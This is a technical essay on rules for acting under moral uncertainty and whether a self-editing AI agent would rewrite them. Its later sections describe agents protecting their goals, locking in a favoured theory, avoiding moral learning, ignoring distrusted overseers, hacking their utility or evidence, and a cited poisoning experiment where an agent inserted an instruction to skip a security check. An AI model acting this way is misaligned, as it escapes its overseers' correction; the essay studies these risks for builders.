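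The defence is that this complaint assumes an exchange rate between moral theories. Moral theories do not usually include a rate for converting their points into those of their rivals, so any rate seems arbitrary, and without one nobody can say that more is at stake on one theory than on another. Gustafsson and Torpman also addressed the problem of counting theories by treating two theories as versions of one if the agent is certain that it will never face a choice on which they differ. This would help little with the five long-run versions, because an agent that acts for many years can seldom be certain of that.

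Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, still thinks that the complaint about stakes depends on dubious comparisons. He rejects the rule anyway, on the strength of a case that needs no comparison between theories. An agent has 50% credence in each of theories T1 and T2 and is about to hear a new argument, which is equally likely to favour either. The argument will raise its credence in the favoured theory to, say, 60%. The agent will then choose between a risky option and a safe one, with these scores:

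| If the argument favours | Option | Score on T1 | Score on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent always takes the risky option, because that option always scores 5 on its new favourite theory. If T1 is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring T1, so the agent can expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 points by T1's standard. It would have got 4 by always playing safe. The sums are the same if T2 is true. The agent's plan is therefore worse than always playing safe on every theory it takes seriously.

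In the simple case, the agent's options depend on which argument it hears. This is a little odd, and Gustafsson offers a more complicated case without that feature. He also extends the objection to My Favourite Option and to expected choiceworthiness with rescaled theories. The trouble in the simple case arises because the agent changes its favourite theory. A permanently fixed mixture would prevent that, but the agent would have to ignore good arguments about which theory is true.

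### Fanaticism

An agent with a good exchange rate between theories can still be prone to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence determines what the agent does because the stakes would be enormous if the theory were true. Suppose the agent's credence in the catastrophe view is one in a million. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness, it still spends everything on prevention as long as a unit of prevention is worth more than about 5 million on that view. In an example from Newberry and Ord, a theory on which killing any insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate the decisions of someone who thinks it almost certainly false.

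Defenders of the rule argue that expected value is the usual guide when we are uncertain about facts, and that it should also guide us when we are uncertain about morality. Lloyd replies that the two cases differ. Someone who bets on hundreds of dice rolls can rely on good and bad luck to average out. But if the long-run view is right about this year's budget, it is right about next year's too, so an agent that funds prevention every year because of a 20% credence will probably be wrong every time. This is a good objection to defending the rule by appeal to long runs of bets, but it doesn't affect the case for considering the stakes in a single decision, such as the doctor's choice among three drugs.

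In 2010, Wei Dai described a case in which a weighted sum and a moral parliament lead to opposite choices. A self-interested agent thinks there is a 1% chance of a singleton, a single power that controls the whole future. If one arises, the agent's prospects are as good as a one in 5 billion chance of owning the universe. Otherwise it will own one five-billionth of the solar system. Project A would raise the chance of a singleton from 1% to 1.001%, and project B would multiply what the agent will own if no singleton arises by a million.

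The agent has 99% credence that the value it gets from resources grows with the logarithm of their amount, so that each tenfold increase adds the same value, and 1% credence that it grows with the square root. Dai puts the resources of the universe at 10¹²⁰ and those of the solar system at 10⁷⁷.

With base-10 logarithms, project B is better by about 6 points on the logarithmic view. On the square-root view, project A is better by about 2 × 10⁴⁵ points. Weighting by credence reduces project A's lead to about 2 × 10⁴³ points, so the weighted sum still overwhelmingly favours project A. In a parliament, however, 99 of the 100 delegates vote for project B.

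Toby Ord, who had developed the parliament with Bostrom, replied that in this case they would calculate the expected value, which favours project A. They meant the parliament for cases with no clear exchange rate between theories, such as how much happiness on a utilitarian theory is worth a broken promise on a Kantian one. He also thought simple majority voting was the wrong rule for a parliament, and preferred a random dictator or bargaining over many decisions at once. With bargaining, the lone square-root delegate could give up most future votes to win this one. He found the example odd as well, because resources matter for what one does with them, and how much good they do is mostly a factual question.

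Dai answered that he had assumed there would be no later decisions. Even if there were, a view with a credence of 10⁻¹⁰ would have almost nothing to trade for this vote, while the weighted sum would still favour project A. Bargaining over more decisions therefore brings the two methods closer together, but they can still disagree.

In his reply, Ord makes the parliament a fallback for when the sum is undefined. Similarly, MacAskill and colleagues' book maximises expected choiceworthiness by default and uses other rules when theories cannot be compared. Fanaticism therefore remains possible wherever the scores are comparable. A builder who finds this unacceptable has to use a non-fanatical rule even when an exchange rate is available, and accept that rule's drawbacks.

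Newberry and Ord describe two of these costs for a parliament. One is that its preferences can run in a circle. Suppose three theories have a third of the credence each, and rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The other cost appears when the parliament takes decisions one at a time. Delegates then cannot give way on something they hardly care about in return for a vote that matters greatly to them, and the resulting series of decisions can be worse on every theory than another that was available. A single vote on everything the agent will ever do would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. (Contracts between theories over time are a partial remedy, with problems of their own.)

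Some drawback of this kind may be unavoidable. Newberry and Ord cite a result by Nick Beckstead (2013), originally about uncertainty over facts, that every approach is reckless, too timid to accept small risks for vast gains, or inconsistent in its preferences from one choice to another.

### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord's preferred parliament is designed to encourage compromise. In the running example, it has 20 delegates from the catastrophe view and 80 from the long-run view. They negotiate and then vote, expecting a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain, because a small minority might win the draw. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Delegates in a real parliament would soon notice this, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that the imaginary ones continue to expect a lottery.

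If prevention and the project are the only options, the delegates have nothing to negotiate about. The project wins the vote 80 to 20 and gets all the resources, as it does under My Favourite Theory. A good compromise would change the result. Suppose the agent could also fund a joint programme that scores 60 points a unit on the catastrophe view and 9.5 on the long-run view. The lottery the delegates expect is worth 20 points a unit to the catastrophe delegates (0.2 × 100) and 9 to the long-run delegates (0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 10). Both groups prefer the joint programme, so they have good reason to vote for it.

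An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness rejects the joint programme, which totals 19.6 against 24 for prevention. It would choose the joint programme only if its credence in the catastrophe view were between about 0.8% and 10%. Newberry and Ord consider this narrow range a weakness of the weighted sum, which tends to favour extreme options over compromises. Whether it is a weakness here again depends on the exchange rate. If the 100 points accurately measure the stakes on the catastrophe view, choosing the joint programme means losing 40 points on that view to gain 4.5 on the other.

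Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the delegates' talks with a formula from economics, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. The agent chooses the option a that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂

Here u₁(a) is theory 1's score for option a, p₁ is the credence in that theory, and d₁ is the theory's score for the disagreement point, which is what would happen if the bargaining failed. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten doesn't change which option is best, so the formula doesn't need an exchange rate between the theories' scores.

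The bargaining approach does need a disagreement point. In a real negotiation, this is what happens if talks fail, such as a strike when a union and an employer can't agree. An agent's moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no such outcome to use. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates and propose choosing whichever gives satisfactory results. The next table applies some of them to the running example, with only prevention and the project available.

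| If bargaining fails | Catastrophe view's score | Long-run view's score | Prevention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each view gets its worst option | 0 | 5 | 20% |
| A random dictator decides | 20 | 9 | 20% |
| The agent spends nothing | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| An existing budget continues, all for the project | 0 | 10 | 0% |

The first row illustrates a general result that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove. With two theories, two options and the worst outcomes as the disagreement point, the solution gives each theory the same expected score as a random dictator would. Here, if h is the share spent on prevention, the formula becomes (100h)^0.2 × (5 − 5h)^0.8, which is highest at h = 0.2.

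Prevention's share doubles in the third row because the long-run view now loses more if there is no agreement. Even prevention is worth 5 points a unit on that view, so spending nothing would be a bad outcome for it, which weakens its bargaining position. In the last row, the default already gives the long-run view its best possible outcome, so no offer can improve on it. A builder who chose this rule to protect a 20% share could therefore lose all of it by choosing the wrong default.

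The rule's result also depends on attitudes to risk. If the catastrophe view is risk-averse, so that its score for prevention rises with the square root of spending, its share falls from 20% to 11% when the worst outcomes are the disagreement point. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money for being risk-averse, and his own theory leaves the share at 20%. He also objects that the Nash formula works only for theories that evaluate risks by their expected value on some scale, which not all moral theories do. When his theory's imaginary agents could gain from a deal but want different terms, he tentatively uses a method that considers only how each agent ranks the possible deals. It picks the deal whose lowest ranking by any agent is as high as possible.

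Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, though they do not think the matter is clear-cut.

### Paying to find out which view is right

A bargaining agent may also see no point in learning more about ethics. Suppose an infallible oracle would reveal which view is correct, for a fee from the 100-unit budget. Without the oracle, a 20/80 split gives the catastrophe view's agent 2,000 points and the long-run view's agent 900. If both agents share the real agent's credences, they expect the same scores with the oracle: 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000 for the catastrophe view's agent and 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 500 = 900 for the long-run view's agent. Neither would pay anything for the answer, although it determines how the whole budget should be spent.

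Lloyd avoids this by making each imaginary agent certain of its own theory. Each then expects the oracle to confirm its theory and expects to receive the whole budget as a result, and both support paying up to 10 units for the oracle's answer. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness would pay up to about 14. Lloyd's remedy works only because the imaginary agents don't share the real agent's doubts, so a builder who uses it must specify their beliefs separately from the real agent's.

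## Checking whether the agent would rewrite its rule

An agent that can edit its own code can replace whichever of these rules its builder chose. Forbidding edits may not work. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on self-improving machines, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro predicts that an intelligent system will treat any such barrier as a problem to solve. It might build a second agent to run the forbidden code, or add a layer of editable software on top of the code it can't change. He recommends accepting that such systems will change themselves and designing them to behave well when they do. For the agent in the running example, that means working out which edits it would want to make.

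### The argument that agents protect their goals

An agent has to judge an edit to itself by the goals it has before the edit. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone. If someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he refuses because he foresees that he would then kill people, which he now thinks would be terrible.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the general tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't cover subgoals. An agent that wants to prevent a pandemic will drop one vaccine programme for a better one. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the paper behind his lecture, uses "drives" for tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts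 them.

Both authors allow exceptions. An agent might delete part of its utility function (the function that scores outcomes for it) if the resources needed to store that part are worth more than the part is likely to be. It might have goals about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. It might also change its goals to influence others. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that gives itself a taste for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and shows this to its rivals as a deterrent. Häggström (2020) describes a paper in which he, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence might modify its utility function to get better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail.

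In the running example, we can calculate how large an offer would justify such an exception. Suppose the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness, and a donor offers to enlarge its 100-unit budget if it permanently deletes the catastrophe view. Its budget now yields 24 points a unit, or 2,400 in total. After the edit, it would spend everything on the long-run project, which its present mixture scores at 8 points a unit. It should therefore refuse the offer if the new budget would be less than 300 units and accept if it would be more.

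### Three kinds of agent

The informal argument assumes that the agent scores its future in a sensible way. Everitt and colleagues made this assumption explicit. In their model, every action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the policy or utility function that it will use at the next step. (A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions.) The agent values an action by a formula of this form:

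value of an action = expected [utility now + γ × value of what follows]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by how they value later steps. A hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future as if its present policy will still determine its actions even after it installs a different one. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the policy it installs will determine its later actions.

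The next table applies the three definitions to an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness and is thinking of rewriting its credence in the catastrophe view. Each entry is the score the agent expects from a unit of next year's budget.

| Kind of agent | Keep 20% | Rewrite to 100% | Rewrite to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 24 | 100 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Realistic | 24 | 24 | 8 |

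The hedonistic agent has an incentive to become certain of the catastrophe view, because it will then score its prevention work at 100 points a unit. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent can install any utility function, its best policy is to install one that gives every outcome the maximum score. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 for ever, after which it has no reason to play well.

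An edit provably makes no difference to the value the ignorant agent calculates. The agent might therefore erase its credence in near-term catastrophe by accident, much as a robot might damage its own circuits.

The realistic agent is the safe one because, if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function. The proof proceeds step by step. A policy that would act worse at the next step lowers the value of the action that installs it, so an optimal agent does not take that action. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents able to modify their utility functions would choose not to. Everitt and colleagues object that his proof showed only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, while theirs covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

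The realistic agent expects 24 points whether it keeps its credence at 20% or rewrites it to 100%, because it would spend everything on prevention in both cases. Rewriting it to any other credence above about 5% gives the same result. The theorem guarantees how the agent acts, and it guarantees the stored credence only to the extent that those actions depend on it. An agent with no other choices to make and nothing more to learn could therefore make any of these rewrites without violating any theorem.

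The result also assumes that the agent knows what each edit would do, and that its beliefs and utility function are independent of the record of past edits, so that it neither likes nor dislikes editing for its own sake. The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's actual choices lead to, and it doesn't stop the agent from tampering with its evidence. The chess program might keep its utility function but reprogram the board to report wins. Similarly, an agent might keep its mixture but arrange to receive only good news about its prevention work.

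### What small mistakes can do

The theorem about realistic agents holds only if the agent chooses perfectly, and no real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that fall slightly short. Its main case is an ε-optimiser, whose choices always come within ε of the best available expected utility. When ε is zero, the theorem holds. With any ε above zero, the agent may edit itself into something much worse.

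The proof is short. Suppose an edit made at the start would cause a loss of δ from step t onwards. Because the agent discounts the future, that loss counts at the start as only γ^(t−1) × δ, and the agent may accept it if this is no more than ε. The loss can therefore be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

up to the most that the agent could ever gain from that point, which is 1/(1−γ) if each step is worth between 0 and 1. For example, if γ is 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10. If ε is 0.1, which is 1% of that, the possible loss is 0.29 after ten steps and 0.82 after twenty. After 44 steps it is the full 10. An edit that would ruin the agent 44 steps from now seems to it today like a rounding error.

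Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that the loss shouldn't trouble anyone who truly discounts the future at this rate, because by that person's own standard it is never more than ε. The danger is greater if a builder cares about the distant future and added the discount only to make planning manageable. That could easily happen in the running example, where the long-run view has 80% of the credence and the long-run project may take many years to pay off.

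Other faults do not get worse in this way. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), however long it runs. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2. Tětek and colleagues proved similar limits for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. Such an agent never accepts an edit that looks worse by its own nearly correct standard. So if a builder typed 18% instead of 20%, the resulting loss would be limited, but no such limit is guaranteed if the agent chooses a little carelessly.

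These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that no human can correct it. Telling the agent that it is careless may not help, because it would use the same careless procedure to decide how to respond.

### Applying the results to each rule

The theorem about realistic agents concerns an agent with one utility function. Only some of the rules for moral uncertainty amount to a single utility function, so the edits an agent has reason to make depend on its rule.

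| Rule | Edit the agent has reason to make | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness, with fixed exchange rates | None that changes its conduct for the worse | Theorem for a single utility function |
| The same, with scores rescaled for each list of options | Freeze the present scale | Calculated from the running example |
| My Favourite Theory | Make the present favourite permanent | Calculated from the running example |
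| Random dictator | Give everything to the view that wins the draw | Calculated from the running example |
| Parliament that edits by majority | Remove the minority | Calculated from the running example |
| Parliament that edits by unanimity | Only edits that no view opposes | Follows from the veto |

With fixed credences and exchange rates, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness has the utility function 0.2 × CW₁ + 0.8 × CW₂, where CW₁ is the catastrophe view's score and CW₂ is the long-run view's. This function gives prevention 24 and the project 8. The theorem applies to it directly, so a realistic agent has reason to keep acting on it, even if the builders made errors in it.

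Rescaled scores are less stable, because adding sabotage of long-run projects to the list of options would move the whole budget to prevention. The project scores 0.8 and prevention 0.2 on the agent's present scale, so by that scale the agent would lose 0.6 points on every unit of budget moved. It would have reason to freeze the scale now, or to make sure that nobody ever adds sabotage to the list.

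### The value of staying open to moral evidence

A fixed utility function might seem to require a fixed mixture, but an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness has a good reason to let its credences change. If it acts now, it gets 24 points a unit. If it could first learn which view is correct, it would fund prevention if the catastrophe view turned out to be correct and the project if the long-run view did:

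0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28

The agent would therefore lose 4 points a unit by freezing the mixture. Bostrom notes that information never has negative value in formal models, because they measure its value by comparing the best decisions made with and without it. He adds that these models assume, among other things, that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. If a partner could see the agent's credences and would leave if they changed, the agent might be better off without the information.

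Information that could never change a decision has no value in these models. Suppose the agent expects an argument to move its credence in the catastrophe view to either 10% or 30%, with equal chances. It would fund prevention in both cases, so the argument is worth nothing to it. An argument that might move the credence to 2% or 38% is worth about 1.5 points a unit, because at 2% the agent would switch to the project. An agent that expected only small changes in its credence would have no reason to keep its ability to learn about ethics. If running that ability used resources, Bostrom's exception for storage costs would even give the agent a reason to delete it. A builder who wants the agent to stay open should therefore check whether any evidence it is likely to encounter could lower its credence below 5%.

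The agent's attitude also depends on how the builder implements moral learning. In the calculation that gave 28, the correct moral theory is an unknown fact. New evidence tells the agent more about that fact, and what the agent values stays the same. A builder could instead store the weights 0.2 and 0.8 in the utility function and have each new argument overwrite them. A realistic agent would judge that process by the weights it has now. If the catastrophe view won, the agent would fund prevention, worth 24 by its present weights. If the long-run view won, it would fund the project, worth 8. The average is

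0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 8 = 11.2

Learning the truth is then worth 11.2 points a unit and staying ignorant is worth 24, so the agent would give up as much as 12.8 points a unit to avoid learning it. These scores are invented, but Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in general terms. If learning changes the initial utility function, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points to the solution. Daniel Dewey's proposal, in which an agent learns its values as it goes along, is equivalent to giving the agent a single utility function that never changes. The moral uncertainty should therefore be part of that function from the start.

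Yudkowsky makes a related point about beliefs. An agent that updates by conditionalisation wants successors that have its own starting credences or properly updated versions of them. It has no general reason to want successors that keep a 20% credence after the evidence has changed.

Even an agent built this way would not welcome every influence on its credences. Suppose a speaker could persuade the agent to lower its credence to 2% whichever view was correct. If the agent listened, it would move the budget to the project and, by its present mixture, lose 16 points per unit with no gain in accuracy. It would have good reason not to listen, and it might also ignore an overseer whose corrections it distrusted.

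### Why My Favourite Theory invites a lock-in

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent uses its favourite theory, currently the long-run view, to rank all its options, including possible edits. If the catastrophe view overtook the long-run view, the agent would move the budget from the project to prevention, a loss of 5 points per unit by the long-run view's scoring.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance of that. If it keeps its rule, the expected value on the long-run view is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 points per unit. If it replaces "follow the favourite theory" with "follow the long-run view", the expected value rises to 10. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.5 points per unit, or 5% of its budget, to make the change.

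The agent could get the same result without touching the rule, by refusing to hear moral arguments or by locking its credences at 20% and 80%. A builder who then checked the file would still find the 20%, although the catastrophe view would no longer have any chance of directing the budget. The outcome also depends on which theory happens by chance to be ahead when the agent first becomes able to edit itself, because the agent can then make that lead permanent. If the catastrophe view were ahead, 100 points a unit would be at stake, and at the same 10% risk the agent would give up as many as 10 points a unit to protect the lead.

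A defender of the rule has a good reply. The agent doesn't follow the long-run view out of loyalty. It follows that view because doing so gives it the best chance of acting on the correct theory, and it would change its favourite only after hearing evidence against it. Suppose new evidence has a 10% chance of raising the catastrophe view to 60%. The agent's possible future credences must average 20%, so otherwise the catastrophe view will fall to about 15.6%. An agent locked onto the long-run view has an 80% chance of acting on the correct theory. An agent that stays open has a chance of

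0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.844 = 82%

If the agent values acting on the correct theory, it should leave its rule alone.

This reply succeeds, but only by giving the agent a different goal. The agent now has a single utility function, which equals 1 when the agent does what the correct theory ranks first and 0 otherwise. The agent uses that function, instead of the long-run view, to evaluate possible edits. The theorem about realistic agents then applies, so the rule is stable.

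But the new goal has the same faults as the old rule. It counts a 100-point mistake and a 5-point mistake as equally bad. In Gustafsson's case of the risky and safe options, always taking the risk matches the correct theory's first choice 60% of the time, compared with 40% for always playing safe. An agent with the new goal would therefore still take the risk, although playing safe is better on both theories. A builder who finds this acceptable should write the new goal into the specification rather than an instruction to do what the favourite theory ranks first, because that instruction gives the agent reason to lock that theory in.

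### Who may edit a parliament

Lloyd's property rights theory gives each view's imaginary agent a share of the resources, but a builder must also decide who has the right to edit the rule. If nobody does, each agent can change only how it spends its own share. If the builder treats that right as another indivisible good, a lottery decides who gets it, and the long-run view has an 80% chance of winning. The winner can then rewrite the rule to give itself the whole budget permanently.

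Before the draw, this lottery has the same expected value on each view as a permanent 20/80 split: 0.2 × 100 = 20 points a unit on the catastrophe view, and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 on the long-run view. Unless the views are risk-averse, a single draw that ends the mixture for good could therefore be acceptable on both. The same is true of a random dictator with the power to edit the rule, so a builder who wants the split to last should not let the lottery decide changes to the rule.

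Whether a moral parliament would rewrite its rule depends on how many votes a change needs. Suppose the delegates have agreed on the joint programme, which scores 60 points per unit on the catastrophe view and 9.5 on the long-run view. If a simple majority can change the rule, the 80 long-run delegates can abolish the other 20 seats and fund only the project. The long-run view then gains 0.5 points per unit, and the catastrophe view loses 60.

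Newberry and Ord's delegates might hesitate, because they expect a lottery to decide the vote. If the long-run delegates propose to take over the parliament, the catastrophe delegates can propose the same for themselves, with a 20% chance of winning. The catastrophe view would then expect 20 points and the long-run view 9, both less than they get from the joint programme. But no lottery is actually held, and the majority always wins. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to study itself in detail before it changes anything. An agent that read its own voting code would discover that there is no lottery, and the fear of losing one would no longer protect the compromise.

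If edits need unanimity, each view's delegates have a veto, and only changes that leave no view worse off can pass. This prevents the long-run delegates from abolishing the minority and the minority from taking over the budget. Abolishing the unanimity requirement would also take a unanimous vote. The veto should cover the rule but not the number of seats. If reallocating seats after new moral evidence also needed unanimity, the delegates who stood to lose seats would always refuse, and the mixture would stay at 20/80 whatever the agent learned.

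### When the delegates would merge

Delegates with vetoes might still agree to replace their parliament with a single weighted sum. Omohundro observes that a system made of many parts often behaves irrationally because parts that are each rational conflict with one another. For example, a parliament with circular preferences could spend resources going from A to B to C and back to A. He expects a self-improving system to look for every such weakness, including those nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them unless the drawbacks are too great. The result would be an agent that maximises one utility function.

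Bostrom is less sure that agents have a strong general reason to remove incoherence from their beliefs. Clever bookies can exploit incoherent beliefs, but an agent that doesn't expect to meet such bookies, or has a policy of never betting, loses little by leaving the incoherence in place and saves the effort of removing it. Similarly, the delegates in a parliament may have little reason to merge unless they often waste resources on circular or badly coordinated votes.

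The delegates would also have to agree on the weights. If they used the agent's credences, 20% and 80%, the merged agent would choose prevention over the joint programme. The long-run view would then fall from 9.5 points a unit to 5, so its delegates would veto the merger. If the catastrophe view had a weight of 5%, the joint programme would score 12.0, prevention 9.75 and the project 9.5, so the merged agent would keep the joint programme and neither side would lose anything. Any weight between about 0.8% and 10% would have the same effect. Delegates who merge by consent may therefore settle on weights very different from the agent's credences.

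After such a merger, a new moral argument that raised the agent's credence in the catastrophe view from 20% to 60% would have no effect unless the agreement said how the weights should respond to evidence. Delegates who are certain of their own theories, as in Lloyd's model, should want such a clause, because each expects the evidence to favour its own theory. Delegates who share the agent's doubts may not think the clause worth adding. Merging is also harder if the views make different forecasts. This reasoning relies on the invented scores and assumes that the imaginary delegates can hold each other to an agreement.

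### Losing the ability to learn

An agent could have every reason to stay open to moral evidence and still lose the ability to learn from it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes how this can happen. The agent in the paper makes an edit whenever it can prove that the edit immediately increases its utility, as judged on its limited data. Some of these edits also enlarge the range of patterns the agent can represent. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch between what makes an edit attractive and what keeps learning possible the utility-learning tension.

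In their example, a program learns to sort points on a line into two classes by fitting a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labelling of ten points, so a perfect fit to ten points doesn't show that the program can predict the next one. If the program adds a degree whenever this improves its score, every step seems beneficial. But without a limit on the degree, it can eventually match any labels, and no fixed amount of data can then guarantee good predictions.

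The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a family of rules as the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the set of all rules it could reach by editing itself has a finite VC dimension. They propose allowing an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a limit on flexibility that the builder fixed before seeing those data. The margin also limits the number of edits. For example, if the error rate starts at 30%, the best achievable rate is 10% and each edit must reduce the true rate by at least 2 points, the agent can make at most ten edits.

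The result doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because a realistic agent considers all the later effects of an edit, including any damage to its ability to learn, while the agent in this model considers only the immediate gain. Many practical systems seem closer to the agent in this model. Wang and colleagues mention coding agents that revise their own tools and memories until a visible set of tests passes.

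Their assumptions require independent examples drawn from a fixed source, and moral arguments rarely arrive that way. A similar failure could still occur. Suppose the agent learns about ethics from people's verdicts on 200 cases. It adds exceptions and qualifications to both of its views until each accounts for every verdict, and could have accounted for the opposite verdicts just as well. Further verdicts would then favour neither view, and the agent's credence would stay at 20% however many it heard. A builder who monitored only the credence might mistake this for stability. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the worry to safety measures such as training on human ratings, which can stop working if the agent has made itself resistant to later updates.

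The two gates help only if the agent cannot weaken them. Wang and colleagues admit that an agent may come under pressure to relax the limit that protects its learning, so the gates need protection, and whatever protects them needs protection too. They suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every edit to the gates to pass the same test, but they do not claim to have solved the problem.

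*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving systems, describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026). One agent could rewrite both a second agent and its own method of improvement. After the researchers planted misleading tasks in its benchmark, the first agent added a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. Nothing in the clean benchmark called for the instruction, so a feature can persist through many edits even if the agent has no reason to protect it.

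## Checking whether the views would trade a fixed share away

If each view's delegates can veto changes to the rule, the long-run delegates cannot abolish the catastrophe view's share. But a veto does not block a change that both sides want, and there will often be such a change if the agent fixes its shares year by year.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has 100 units to spend in each of two years, and always gives 20 to prevention and 80 to the long-run project. In year one, a unit covers three days of prevention work or one day of project work. In year two, it covers one day of prevention work or three days of project work. Both sets of delegates know these rates. To keep the sums short, assume that each side counts only its own kind of work.

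| Arrangement | Prevention's units in year one | Prevention's units in year two | Days of prevention | Days on the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 20 | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| Swap | 40 | 0 | 120 | 360 |

The swap is better for both views, so it is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that is better for at least one view and worse for none. Prevention still receives 40 of the 200 units, or 20%, so only the yearly share has changed.

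People with different moral views can gain from trade in the same way. In an example from Ord's *Moral Trade*, Victoria gives 1% of her income to a cause she would not support so generously for its own sake. In return, she roughly doubles the amount of animal suffering she prevents, which matters much more to her.

### Worldview diversification

Some charitable funders divide their money among several moral outlooks they find plausible, a practice called worldview diversification. Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) objects that when funders do this by giving each cause a set amount every year, their grants imply inconsistent exchange rates between causes.

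In Sempere's example, a funder's grants in one year imply that it prefers 10 units of good in cause A to 2 in cause B, and 3 units in B to 5 in A. A unit of A must then be worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of B. The next year, opportunities are worse in A and better in B, but the budgets stay the same. The funder might now pay for 4 units of A with money that could have bought 6 units of B, which implies that a unit of A is worth more than 1.5 units of B. The second year's numbers are illustrative and not Sempere's. If the funder had moved money towards A in the first year and towards B in the second, it would have done more good in both causes.

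The agent with fixed shares is inconsistent in the same way. In year two it gives up three days on the project for each extra day of prevention, though in year one it declined to gain three days of prevention for each day given up on the project. Sempere notes that choosing which view to follow by a yearly lottery has the same fault. With a 20% chance of prevention each year, the agent can expect 80 days of prevention and 320 on the project, the same as with fixed shares.

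Sempere quotes a 2017 post by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that planned to divide its money into separate pools, each with its own standards for grants. The foundation also saw some appeal in a principle for exceptional cases, under which it would take an opportunity to do a huge and unusual amount of good according to one worldview if the sacrifice according to another was modest and ordinary. This principle would prevent the most wasteful refusals to trade. But a return of three days for one might not count as huge, so an agent could still miss many trades of that size.

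One practical reply to the objection is that budgets vary unpredictably, so a funder cannot make its last unit of money do equal good in every year. That is a fair point against trying to equalise results across years, but the swap doesn't require this, because it changes only who spends the money in each year, not how much is spent. If the catastrophe delegates give up their fifth of the second budget for 20 extra units in year one, both sides gain as long as the second budget is between about 33 and 300 units. Delegates who expect larger variations could make the terms depend on the budget.

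The other reply, that organisations need steady funding, usually justifies a minimum level of funding rather than a fixed share. A prevention team that receives 40 units one year and none the next may have to close, and its staff may not come back. But if the team can survive on 10 units a year, the agent can give it 30 in year one and 10 in year two. That pays for 100 days of prevention and 340 days on the project, so both sides keep half of their gains from the full swap.

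### What a self-editing agent would keep

An agent whose delegates can change the rule by unanimous vote would therefore not keep the fixed yearly share. It could keep the 20% as an endowment that the delegates may trade. Anyone who checks the accounts in year two will then find no spending on prevention and may think the agent has dropped the catastrophe view. The builder needs a record of what the delegates received in exchange to tell a trade from a failure.

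Lloyd describes a similar contract within his property rights theory. Two theories have 50% credence each. One gives the most weight to something the agent can buy only in the first period, and the other to something it can buy only in the second. If the agent spends each theory's share separately, each theory gets a score of 750. If the agent instead spends the whole first budget according to the first theory and the whole second budget according to the other, each gets 1,100.

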